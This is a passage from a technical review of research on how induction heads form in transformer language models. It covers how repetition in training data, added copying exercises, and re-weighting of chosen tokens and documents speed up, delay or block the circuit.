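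In the first stage, the model ignores the context and guesses among the labels it has memorized for the item. In the second, it also uses the labels in the context, but ignores which items they belong to. In the third, it uses the item-label pairs.

A simplified version of the task shows how labels alone can help. Suppose there are two assignments and $K$ items, each with its own label. The final item then has two possible labels. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to another item and must be wrong. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, so the expected accuracy is

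$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1},$$

or 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Models that could use only the second-stage circuit closely matched these values. An induction head does the opposite, because it makes a label more likely when it finds it in the context.

None of the three circuits contains an induction head, but the final one has the same first layer as an induction circuit, where each label attends to the item just before it, as in a previous-token head. The second layer then combines information from several pairs instead of finding one match. When Minegishi and colleagues used a single assignment and always included the final item in the context, the same model formed an ordinary induction circuit.

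The earlier stages do not seem necessary for the final one. A model restricted to the final circuit's attention patterns from the start went straight to 100% accuracy, but this shows only that the earlier circuits are unnecessary once those patterns are in place. Stronger evidence comes from unrestricted models, which also reached 100% in a single jump when the drawings of each item varied a lot or when the context had at least 16 pairs.

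The items are vectors of random numbers, and each "drawing" is a noisy copy of one. But even a single jump can hide intermediate circuits. In models with two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly even though the attention patterns changed abruptly.

### What a blocking experiment would have to show

Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to test their hypothesis. The five explanations predict different results:

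| Explanation | Prediction if induction heads cannot form |
|---|---|
| Function-vector heads need induction first | They do not form, and abstractive accuracy stays low |
| The model reuses available heads | They still form, perhaps later or in other heads |
| Both kinds need the same earlier part | They form only if the block leaves that part intact |
| The same heads do both jobs | They form without the induction component |
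| The early scores reflect attention to example answers | They form, and may still score high on prefix matching |

To refute the hypothesis, the blocked model has to develop function-vector heads, and removing those heads has to reduce its accuracy on abstractive tasks. The model also has to lack working induction heads throughout training, because even a brief appearance could start the later mechanism. Testing whether the model can copy repeated random tokens is a better check for this than measuring prefix matching alone. The few-shot prompts should leave out the correct answer, since an ordinary model could otherwise gain an advantage by copying it.

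Confirming the hypothesis is harder because, if function-vector heads fail to form, the block may have damaged something else that they need. For example, preventing attention to the previous token would also disable the first half of the final circuit that Minegishi and colleagues found. Blocking matching or copying, the other two parts that clamping revealed, would be better because it would leave previous-token heads alone. A control run with an equally large but unrelated disruption should still develop function-vector heads. The longer induction heads are delayed, the later function-vector heads should form.

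If function-vector heads still form in the blocked model but later than usual, induction helps them develop but is not necessary. If the block only weakens induction heads and function-vector heads form normally, they don't need strong induction heads but may still need weak ones. Loss masking, which *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* uses to test the hypothesis, has this limitation because it removes the training signal for copying without making induction heads impossible.

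## 2024 to 2026: adding and removing repetition in language data

An induction head lowers the loss only where a text repeats itself. The synthetic experiments showed that burstiness helps the circuit form, but they used images or random symbols. Researchers later studied how much repetition a language model's training text must contain, and whether adding more makes the model better at using its context.

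### When induction heads form in ordinary text

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Gotlieb Wilcox and Nathan Schneider trained small language models on a billion tokens of web text each. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences a model reads before each weight update) and the context length $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). They dated the formation of induction heads to the point where the highest prefix-matching score of any head began to climb.

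They then fitted a formula to 35 models, six of which were Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. The number of updates before the climb was roughly

$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Each update covers $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens is $574{,}000\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$. (The constant is $e^{13.26}$. The February 2026 preprint prints it as 750,000, which does not match that exponent.)

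The Pythia models have a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, so by the formula their induction heads should start to form after about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Yin and Steinhardt first saw them around update 1,000, but looked at only eight checkpoints per model. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the formula gives 2,800 updates but only 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size makes the heads form after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens.

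Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three random seeds each, which gives a sense of how accurate the formula is:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates by the formula | Updates measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

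The formula is useful for estimates, but it can be wrong by a factor of 1.6, which is much larger than the variation between seeds. Including model size did not improve the prediction, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a nearly twofold difference between a model with 50 million parameters and one with 7 billion.

### How much repetition the heads need

Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, so varying context length alone does not isolate the effect of repetition. Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and context length fixed and selected chunks of web text to vary the share containing a repeated pair of tokens from 30% to 100%. At 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the prefix-matching score climb more steeply and end higher, but had no clear effect on when the climb began. The study compared only seven settings, so it could easily have missed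 a modest effect on timing. Chunks without repeated pairs may also differ from the rest in topic and style.

For finer control, they separated two properties of a text. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context, and so give the model an opportunity to copy. *Reliability* is the share of those opportunities in which the next token is the same as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, have the same next token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

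They generated 64-token sequences using the pair statistics of web text. The first half of each sequence had no repeats, and the second half had a set frequency and reliability. They trained one model for each of 60 combinations and fitted a curve to the results. With frequency $f$ and reliability $r$, the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of 0.5 when

$$r = 0.156\,f^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 0.01, the reliability has to be about 0.89. It has to be 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.16 at 0.9. Weaker heads form slightly below the curve, for example at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but no heads form further below it.

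Reliability matters more than frequency. A text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1 has as many repeated pairs as one with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but induction heads formed only with the second. This may be because copying reduces the loss more when repetition is reliable. In a rough calculation, if a model without copying gives the right token a probability of 1%, copying with the best possible confidence reduces the loss by 0.13 nats per token in the text with low reliability and by 0.38 in the text with high reliability.

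Aoyama and colleagues also measured both properties in four real training corpora. The table shows the averages over 64-token stretches, using GPT-2's tokeniser, next to the reliability that the fitted curve requires at the same frequency.

| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web text) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb (web text) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
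| Dolma (mixed sources) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The ordinary-text models trained on CC-100, and those with a context length of 64 formed induction heads after about 20,000 updates, even though by this measure the corpus has far too little repetition for them to form. The comparison is rough because the synthetic frequencies apply only to the second half of each sequence, but this difference is too small to explain the gap.

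The more likely explanation is that real repetition is uneven. In the synthetic sequences, every token had the same chance of being followed by the token that had followed it earlier. In real text, the second half of a split name follows the first half almost every time, while "the" seldom precedes the same word twice. A corpus with a low average repetition rate can therefore still contain many pairs that a head could copy reliably. The curve shows how frequency and reliability trade off, but it is not a suitable threshold for a real corpus.

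### What else matters near the boundary

Texts with the same amount of repetition can still differ in ways that affect the circuit. Aoyama and colleagues built nine artificial languages to test three such properties: whether each token influences the next, whether tokens fall into categories, like nouns and verbs, whose members are followed by similar tokens, and whether a few tokens are much more common than the rest. They trained models on each language at three levels of repetition.

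No language produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.1. When both were 0.9, every language in which tokens influence their successors produced them. Categories and token frequencies mattered only near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, where the only language to produce induction heads had all three properties of natural language. This agrees with earlier findings that skewed frequencies help in-context learning. But each condition has only one result, and Nguyen and Reddy found that chance can decide the outcome near a threshold.

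Models trained on languages in which tokens do not influence their successors had no head with a high prefix-matching score, even with the most repetition. But these models often copied correctly, and some heads strongly raised the logit of the right token. They may have copied by a mechanism that the score does not detect. Aoyama and colleagues do not explain this.

### Why repetition shortens the plateau

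These experiments show whether induction heads form. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies how long they take to form, starting with a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A model reads $T$ random vectors of $d$ numbers each and has to apply a fixed transformation to one of them, which is always in the same position. It has to learn both which vector to attend to and what the transformation is.

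As in Reddy's account of induction, attention has no reason to change until the model has learned some of the rest, which here is the transformation. That is slow at first, because an untrained model gives the relevant vector only $1/T$ of its attention. If the relevant vector appears $R$ times in the context, it gets $R$ times as much attention from the start. The length of the plateau is then proportional to

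$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{R},$$

so doubling the repetition halves the plateau. Simulations matched this almost exactly. In a two-layer transformer on a more realistic version of the task, the plateau was proportional to $(T/R)^{0.80}$ instead, and doubling the repetition shortened it by about 43%.

Zucchet and colleagues then turned to a task that requires induction. The model reads a list of token pairs, then the first token of one pair, and must produce the second. Without repetition, the training time needed to reach 5% accuracy was proportional to

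$$V^{0.79}\,P^{2.25},$$

where $V$ is the number of different tokens and $P$ is the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the vocabulary made learning take 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs made it take 4.8 times as long. They suspect that the second exponent is so high because the model has to learn two attention patterns together, one in each layer. It is also close to the quadratic growth that Muşat and colleagues later derived for their minimal model.

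Repeating the relevant pair within the context made the model learn up to four times faster, even when the test sequences had no repetition. Another kind of repetition, asking about two particular tokens unusually often across the training set, made learning up to twice as fast. A model quickly learns to handle a few very common tokens, which draws its attention to the right positions and helps it learn the rest.

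With heavy repetition, training loss fell faster, but test accuracy sometimes began to rise only late in training. If the relevant pair appears several times, the model can often succeed by giving the most common answer in the context, without matching anything. This strategy fails on sequences without repetition.

Two of these results seem to conflict with those from web text. First, repetition shortened the plateau here, but on web text it had no clear effect on when the climb began. These are different measurements, and a score that starts to climb at the same time but climbs more steeply still reaches any given level sooner. Second, longer contexts delayed induction here but reduced the number of updates needed on web text. Every extra pair in the synthetic task is a distraction, while a longer context in web text also means more tokens per update and more repetition. As the context grows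 from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the frequency in CC-100 rises from 0.17 to 0.46 and the reliability from 0.07 to 0.14. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that these benefits eventually level off and the distraction outweighs them. That would fit the 2,048-token models in the first table, which formed induction heads much later than the formula implies.

### Predicting two tokens at once

An early result on speeding up induction head formation came from changing the training objective rather than the data. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models at Meta to predict several future tokens from each position instead of only the next one.

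To see how this affects induction, they trained models with 1 million to 1 billion non-embedding parameters on children's stories. In the test stories, they replaced the characters' names with random two-token names. Once a name has appeared, a model can predict its second token from the first by induction, but hardly in any other way.

Models with up to 30 million parameters did far better at induction if they had trained to predict two tokens at once, and some of those trained to predict only the next token learned almost no induction. The advantage disappeared at 100 million parameters and above. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that predicting further ahead teaches a model to move information between positions, which it needs for induction, and that the extra objective no longer helps once the model has learned this.

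Replacing the children's stories with better data, a mixture of 90% books and 10% stories, had much the same effect as the extra objective. The models learned induction early without the objective, and only the two smallest sizes still benefited from it. The experiment measured copying accuracy rather than attention heads, and it took each model's best result over as many as 90 passes through the data. It therefore shows that the objective helped very small models learn to copy, but gives little evidence of how much sooner induction heads formed.

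Forming induction heads sooner also may not help much. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size with a fixed budget of a billion tokens, induction heads formed in fewer updates, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. Batch size affects much more than induction heads, so a cleaner test would add training on copying and keep the other settings fixed.

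### Mixing copying exercises into pretraining

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran such a test with models of 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained the models on the Pile, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and added short copying exercises to some runs. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third used an equal mixture of the two. At the start of training, each natural text had a 50% chance of being preceded by an exercise, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. Every model of a given size trained for the same number of updates, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

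The reversed exercises serve as a comparison. In A B C – C B A, an induction head at the second B would attend to the first C, but the correct next token is A. Reversed exercises therefore train the model on repeated tokens, but literal induction gives wrong answers on them. The models could in principle have developed heads for backward copying, but scores for these heads stayed near zero in every run.

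Sabry and Belz report that the exercises made induction heads emerge "earlier" in the two smaller models. They use "earlier" to mean closer to the input, by about three layers at 130 million parameters and two at 500 million. They measured the heads only at the end of training, so nobody knows whether the heads also formed sooner.

They claim more broadly that the exercises reliably increased induction-head activity, but their results support this only for the smaller models. Among the top-scoring heads of each layer, they counted those with a positive induction score. The best of the three exercise mixtures raised this number from 3 to 5 at 130 million parameters and from 7 to 8 at 500 million. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had 12 such heads, while the model trained with the best exercise mixture had 6. The natural-text model also had higher top scores in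 the early layers.

### Few-shot results

The exercises made almost no difference to scores on 14 standard benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt. The billion-parameter models averaged between 23.6% and 24.3%, whatever they had trained on. But many of these scores are close to guessing. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, they ranged from 26.6% to 27.7%. Models this weak could differ a lot in how well they use examples and still get similar scores.

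A more informative test used 19 simple tasks from Eric Todd and colleagues, such as capitalising a word or picking the first item in a list. Each prompt had ten worked examples.

| Parameters | Natural text only | Forward copying | Reversed copying | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 5.3% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 500 million | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| 1 billion | 20.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 14.9% |

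At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text was clearly the best, even on extractive tasks, where training on copying might seem most useful. It picked the first of three listed items correctly 69% of the time, compared with 52% for the model also trained on forward copying.

The results for the smallest models are weak evidence about in-context learning. When Sabry and Belz shuffled the answers among the worked examples, the 130-million-parameter models did no worse, so they were probably not learning the task from the examples. The larger models did worse after the shuffling.

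### A high score and a head the model relies on

A head's induction score does not show whether the model relies on that head, so Sabry and Belz also removed heads from the finished models. They describe this as removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, but no layer had more than 24 heads and they always removed at least one, so they removed exactly one head per layer, or 4–8% of the total. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the 19 tasks after removing the top induction head in each layer, and after removing a random head in each layer instead.

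| Training text | 130 million parameters | 500 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward copying | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reversed copying | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing induction heads always hurt more than removing random heads, and at every model size it hurt the natural-text model most. Sabry and Belz conclude that induction heads are more "load-bearing" in models trained on natural text alone, while adding the exercises creates spare ones.

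The pattern is weaker than it first appears. At 130 million parameters, a drop of 22.6% is only 1.2 percentage points, and removing random heads from the same model raised its score by 0.9 points. At 500 million, subtracting the effect of removing random heads changes the order. The drop due to induction heads is then 10.4% in the natural-text model, 14.1% in the forward-copying model and 12.5% in the model trained on both copying directions. At a billion parameters, the natural-text model still has the largest drop, at 15.5%, but the reversed-copying model is close behind at 13.6%.

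A small drop could also mean either that the exercises produced heads the model hardly uses, or that they produced several useful heads that can substitute for one another, as in the two-layer network that Singh and colleagues clamped. Removing progressively more induction heads would help distinguish these cases, since a model with interchangeable heads should lose little performance at first and then fail.

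In the smaller models, forward copying exercises moved high-scoring induction heads to earlier layers but did not improve few-shot performance on the 19 tasks. Stronger or earlier signs of induction heads therefore don't show that a model has become better at in-context learning or depends more on those heads. In the artificial languages, some models copied well without any high-scoring head. Experiments that speed up induction head formation need to measure the score, the behaviour and the effect of removing the heads separately.

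### Did the exercises displace useful text?

Because the number of updates was fixed, the exercises replaced some of the natural text, which may have hurt the billion-parameter models regardless of any effect on induction. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that this may explain some of the results.

Their data appear to support this explanation strongly. Every model trained with exercises had higher perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on held-out text. At a billion parameters, it rose from 14.1 to 14.9 for all three kinds of exercise. Scores on the 19 tasks also fell by about the same amount for all three. If practice at forward copying had itself caused the harm, the reversed exercises should have had a different effect, because induction gives wrong answers on them.

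Preliminary runs at 130 million parameters suggest how much natural text the exercises displaced. Lengthening the forward exercises from 5 random tokens to 500 barely changed perplexity, which went from 23.8 to 24.0. Making them more common raised it much more, from 21.8 without exercises to 23.9, 26.0 and 31.4 when the initial chance of an exercise was 25%, 50% and 100%. This would be expected if each exercise, however short, took up a whole training sequence. In that case, the main runs lost between a fifth and a quarter of their natural text. The random tokens could also have raised perplexity directly, so these results do not prove that displacement was the cause.

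Displacement would also explain the ablation result at a billion parameters. A model trained on less natural text gets fewer of the tasks right, so it has fewer correct answers that could depend on its induction heads. The natural-text model's score doubled between 500 million and a billion parameters, so even a modest setback in training could lower the score by several points at the larger size.

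Two further comparisons would settle most of this, one with a model trained on the same reduced amount of natural text and no exercises, and one with a model whose exercises contain random tokens that never repeat. Until someone runs them, the study is good evidence that this way of adding copying practice does not help, but it is poor evidence that stronger induction heads are useless. Re-weighting tokens already in the training text avoids the problem because the model is still trained on all of that text.

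## 2025 to 2026: re-weighting chosen training tokens and documents

Researchers can change how much each token or document in the existing text counts in the training loss, instead of adding copying exercises. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers measured which data the induction circuit responds to, changed the weight of that data, retrained the model and checked whether induction heads formed earlier, later or not at all.

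### Measuring what a head responds to

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. For a neural network, the influence is a small shift in the training data.

They start from a trained model and consider many slight variations of its weights, counting a variation less the more it raises the loss. For each attention head, they let only that head's weights vary and record how much the overall loss rises on average. The head's susceptibility to a token is the rate at which this average would change if the token, in its context, counted slightly more in the training data. It equals

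$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\right],$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss from varying head $C$, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after context $x$, and $L$ is the overall loss. The covariance depends only on variations of one trained model, so nobody has to retrain the model to measure it.

The sign is easiest to interpret after subtracting each head's average. A negative value means changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on this token, so the head probably helps to predict it. An induction head should have a negative value for "Dursley" after the second "Mrs". A positive value means the head makes the token harder to predict, perhaps by raising the probability of a different one.

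### Turning the measurement around

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities to choose training data. Let $\mu$ be the list of averages, one per head, and $h$ the list of token weights. For small changes,

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh,$$

where $\chi$ is a table of susceptibilities with one row per head and one column per token. Someone who wants a particular change in the heads can solve for the weights:

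$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

There are far more tokens than heads, so many different weightings would produce the same change. The pseudoinverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ picks the smallest one.

A made-up case with two heads and two kinds of token shows how this works. Suppose that giving repeated pairs one more unit of weight raises the first head's average by 3 and the second's by 1, while for word endings the effects are 1 and 3. To move the heads apart, raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1, the solution is to raise repeated pairs by 0.5 and lower word endings by 0.5:

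$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising both kinds of token by 0.25 is enough to raise both heads by 1. Each pattern across the heads (moving together or moving apart) is paired with one pattern across the tokens. In a real table, principal component analysis finds these paired patterns and orders them by how much of the variation they explain.

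### Why the second component marks induction

Baker and colleagues studied a language model with 3 million parameters, two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each token has sixteen susceptibilities, one per head. In Wang and Murfet's analysis, the first principal component explains about 96% of the variation in these susceptibilities. All heads' susceptibilities change together along this component, which mostly separates the beginnings of words from their ends.

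The second component explains only about 2%, but it separates the induction circuit from the rest of the model. In Baker and colleagues' analysis, the two induction heads and the first-layer heads that work with them fall on one side and all other heads on the other. The same split appeared in four independently trained models. Tokens at the negative end tend to complete a pair that occurred earlier in the context and is rare in general (the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time). In one abstract about an enzyme, the strongest negative values fall on rare biological terms, but only from their second appearance. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows the same model through training and shows that the second component widened for induction tokens while the circuit was forming.

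The positive end of the component consists largely of word endings, so the component reflects a contrast between two kinds of token and is not a pure marker of induction. The heads also separate less cleanly if the analysis does not first put them on the same scale.

The experiment also differs from the case the formula describes. The formula covers small changes to a finished model that already has an induction circuit, whereas Wang and Murfet made large changes to the data and trained new models that started without one. They also changed only the weights at the negative end, although the formula would shift word endings in the opposite direction. The experiment tests whether the tokens that a finished circuit responds to are also the tokens that cause it to form.

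### Training with weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4

Wang and Murfet gave each token a score $p$ on the second component and multiplied its training loss by

$$w = 1 + (a-1)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ -\tfrac{p}{2}\right)\right).$$

Tokens with scores below −2 get the weight $a$, those above 0 keep a weight of 1, and the rest get a weight in between. With $a = 4$, a token with a score of −1 gets a weight of 2.5. The researchers trained four models with different random seeds for each of $a = 0$, 1, 2 and 4. To save computation, they scored only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and repeated it for up to about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms.

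With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and previous-token heads were weaker too. With weights of 2 and 4, induction heads formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three.

Wang and Murfet conclude that suppression prevented the circuit from forming *entirely*, which is slightly stronger than these results support. The runs also stopped at about 20,000 steps, so they do not rule out a very long delay.

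The previous-token heads are weaker too, so this method cannot cleanly test what depends on induction heads alone. Wang and Murfet studied control over the circuit but did not measure the in-context score or few-shot accuracy, so their experiment does not show what the circuit is for.

### Side effects

A weight of 0 reduced the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns to about a tenth of their usual size, as intended, but it also somewhat changed their susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. With weights of 2 and 4, the other susceptibilities stayed much the same.

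The ordinary model had the lowest loss on the original text, and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest. The models with weights of 2 and 4 formed induction heads sooner than the ordinary model but still had higher loss. This is expected because giving some tokens more weight gives the others relatively less. For most settings, the loss curves separated around when the circuit normally forms, but with a weight of 4 they separated earlier. These comparisons use one model per setting.

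### Whether the theory was needed

Measuring susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. A program that searches the text for repeated pairs would need almost no computation and would find many of the same tokens. Wang and Murfet did not compare the two methods, so although their results are good evidence that training on these tokens builds the circuit, they give little support to the claim that susceptibilities are the best way to find them.

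Their other main experiment is more informative about the theory, because the right data is not obvious in advance. Transformers had to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, but checking the nesting and just counting the brackets gave the same answers on the training data. On test strings where the two rules disagree, a score of 1 means that the model checks nesting and 0 means that it counts. The average over 100 models was 0.31. Re-weighting strings that susceptibilities marked as hard for the nesting rule lowered the average to 0.004, and re-weighting strings marked as hard for the counting rule raised it to 0.50. The second set was predicted to make counting harder, but later measurements suggested that it had made nesting easier instead.

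*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores chatbot answers and tends to favour long, heavily formatted ones. Re-weighting its training examples raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on cases where the wrong answer has the favoured style, and lowered it by 14.0 points on cases where the right answer does. The method can therefore work in much larger models, although it targeted the model's behaviour here rather than a known circuit.

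### Weighting the same tokens at different times

Wang and Murfet kept their weights fixed throughout training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether a token's effect depends on when the model trains on it. They measured influence, which is how much giving one token more weight would change the loss on another. Influence is the same kind of covariance as a susceptibility, with the second token's loss in place of the head's measurement.

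Influence should change most during a sudden transition. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the slight variations of a model already behave as they would after the transition, and that the losses on two tokens differ by $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ between the two states. Being spread over both states adds

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

to the covariance of the two losses. If induction lowers both losses by 3 nats, this term is 2.25 when the variations are evenly split, but only 0.09 when 1% of them have made the transition.

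To check this, Lee and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter version of Pythia and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence between sequences of random tokens. Each sequence repeated itself but had no tokens in common with the others, so only a general copying ability could connect them. As induction heads formed, the influence between the repeated parts rose sharply, while the influence between the other parts hardly changed. The heads' induction scores started to rise slightly earlier, so influence could not be used to detect the transition in advance.

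They then trained a model with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by 4 during a single 500-step window. They identified these tokens by looking for token pairs that had already occurred in the context. Each run used a different window, but the starting weights, the data and its order were the same in every run. Without the extra loss weighting, induction heads formed at around step 7,000.

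| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Formed later, or did not become stable |
| 2,000–2,500 | Formed at about the usual time, and the score stayed high for longer |
| 3,000–3,500 | Formed sooner |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Score jumped during the window, with heads as early as step 5,000 |

(Lee and colleagues describe five runs but list these six windows.)

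### Why early weighting might do harm

Lee and colleagues attribute the delay to interference. Early in training, the losses on different induction tokens do not yet fall together, so learning one repeated pair does not help the model predict the others and may make its predictions worse. From about step 2,000, the losses become more closely linked, and extra weight on any of these tokens helps with all of them.

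This describes the problem but not what the model learns instead. It might learn the particular pairs as fixed associations, or learn to favour any token that has already appeared. Zucchet and colleagues saw a related problem when heavy repetition let a model succeed without matching anything. Reddy's account, that some copying has to come before matching, would explain why some early windows have no effect, but not why others are harmful.

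The evidence that extra weight in early windows does harm is weaker than the evidence that it helps in later ones. Lee and colleagues argue that any differences must come from the timing, since everything else was identical. But they trained only one model per window, and it might have reacted as strongly to some other disturbance at the same point. Putting extra weight on unrelated tokens in the same early windows, with several seeds, would show whether the induction tokens cause the harm.

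Wang and Murfet's models had extra weight on similar tokens from the first step and still formed induction heads sooner than usual in a model of about the same size. Any harm from early weighting must therefore be small enough for later weighting to more than offset it. Part of the damage in the short early windows may also have come from the sudden return to normal weights.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) reports a similar change in how data affects a model of moving particles. The attention heads' susceptibility to data with many collisions was positive early in training, then quickly turned negative as the model learned to handle collisions. This is consistent with a period in which such data starts to help, but the change appeared only in the attention heads, not in the model as a whole, and the measurement did not involve changing the training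 data.

### Tracing an induction head to documents

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the documents that contribute most to an induction head. They retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters using the original settings, and chose the strongest induction head in each.

Their method compares two directions in which the head's weights could move. One would make the head better at copying, which they measure by how much it raises the logit of the right token in repeated random sequences. The other is the direction in which training on a given document pushes the weights. With $f$ as the copying measure and $\mathcal{L}(z)$ as the loss on document $z$, the document's influence is

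$$I(z) = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla f,$$

where all the gradients concern only the chosen head's weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss and corrects for the fact that some weights are easier to move than others. Influence is positive if learning to predict the document would also make the head copy better.

They scored every document in the stretch of training where the head forms, which for the smallest model was about a million documents, from step 1,000 to step 1,999. The highest-scoring tenth accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Many of these documents hardly look like useful training text, such as XML files with long encoded strings, code, LaTeX formulas, database rows and meaningless repetitions of the same few letters. In two larger models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the top documents more often repeated a structure,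 such as a list of similar phrases or a table of months and numbers.

### Deleting and duplicating the documents

To test these scores, Chen and colleagues retrained the models without the most influential documents, or with an extra copy of each. In most cases, they changed about a tenth of the documents in the window. Deleting the influential documents delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random documents had almost no effect. The method also worked for previous-token heads.

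The models with deletions eventually reached induction scores similar to those of the other models, while Wang and Murfet almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming by using a weight of 0. Their method had a stronger effect because it removes most of the training signal for induction wherever it occurs. Deleting the top tenth of documents in one stretch of training leaves about half of the positive influence in place.

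Two controls suggest that the method finds more than obvious repetition. Chen and colleagues inserted other documents with the same repeated token pairs and triples and similar predictability and subject matter, but these helped less than the documents chosen by influence. Choosing documents only by their effect on the head's attention also worked less well, so the copying half of the circuit matters for finding the right data. They also removed the head to measure how much it contributed to correct predictions, and the results agreed with the prefix-matching scores.

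Tracking a single head is riskier in larger models. In the smallest model, documents chosen for one induction head also affected the others, and all the heads kept their roles. In the model with 160 million parameters, some induction heads became much weaker after an intervention while others became stronger. Xu found that even in ordinary training, the two induction heads that were strongest when they formed in a model called OLMoE later stopped doing induction. Their attention to the correct token fell from about 160 times the level of uniform attention to between 1 and 3 times that level.

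Chen and colleagues also had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 documents of the smallest Pythia model, then write programs to generate text with those patterns. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction score at the end of the window from 0.43 to 0.49 in the smallest model and from 0.51 to 0.56 in the largest. Patterns from the largest model's documents raised its score only to 0.52.

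Adding influential data did not noticeably affect the models' loss on Wikipedia text or their knowledge of facts, whereas Sabry and Belz's copying exercises made their models worse. The copying exercises also involved much more data, possibly displacing up to a quarter of all the natural text, while even 100,000 added documents correspond to only about 98 training steps.

### The effect on the in-context score

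The same interventions changed the in-context score, which Chen and colleagues measured on Wikipedia text by comparing the average loss over the first 50 tokens with the loss at the 500th. Deleting influential documents reduced how much the models gained from context, and duplicating them increased it, at about the same time as the induction scores changed. They present this as direct causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning.

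Chen and colleagues found more than a correlation, because the in-context score changed when they changed the induction heads. But they did not change the induction heads alone. A document full of long-range repetition trains the whole model, including any other parts that help it predict repeated text, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden causes remain possible. They could have tested for them by removing the induction heads from the models trained on duplicated documents. If the extra gain from context had disappeared, that would have been much stronger evidence that it came from those heads.

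As with smeared keys, the in-context score mostly reflects copying, so the result doesn't show whether induction heads matter for learning a task from examples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* studies that question in a larger model by masking the loss on tokens that could be copied.

### Is there a sensitive period?

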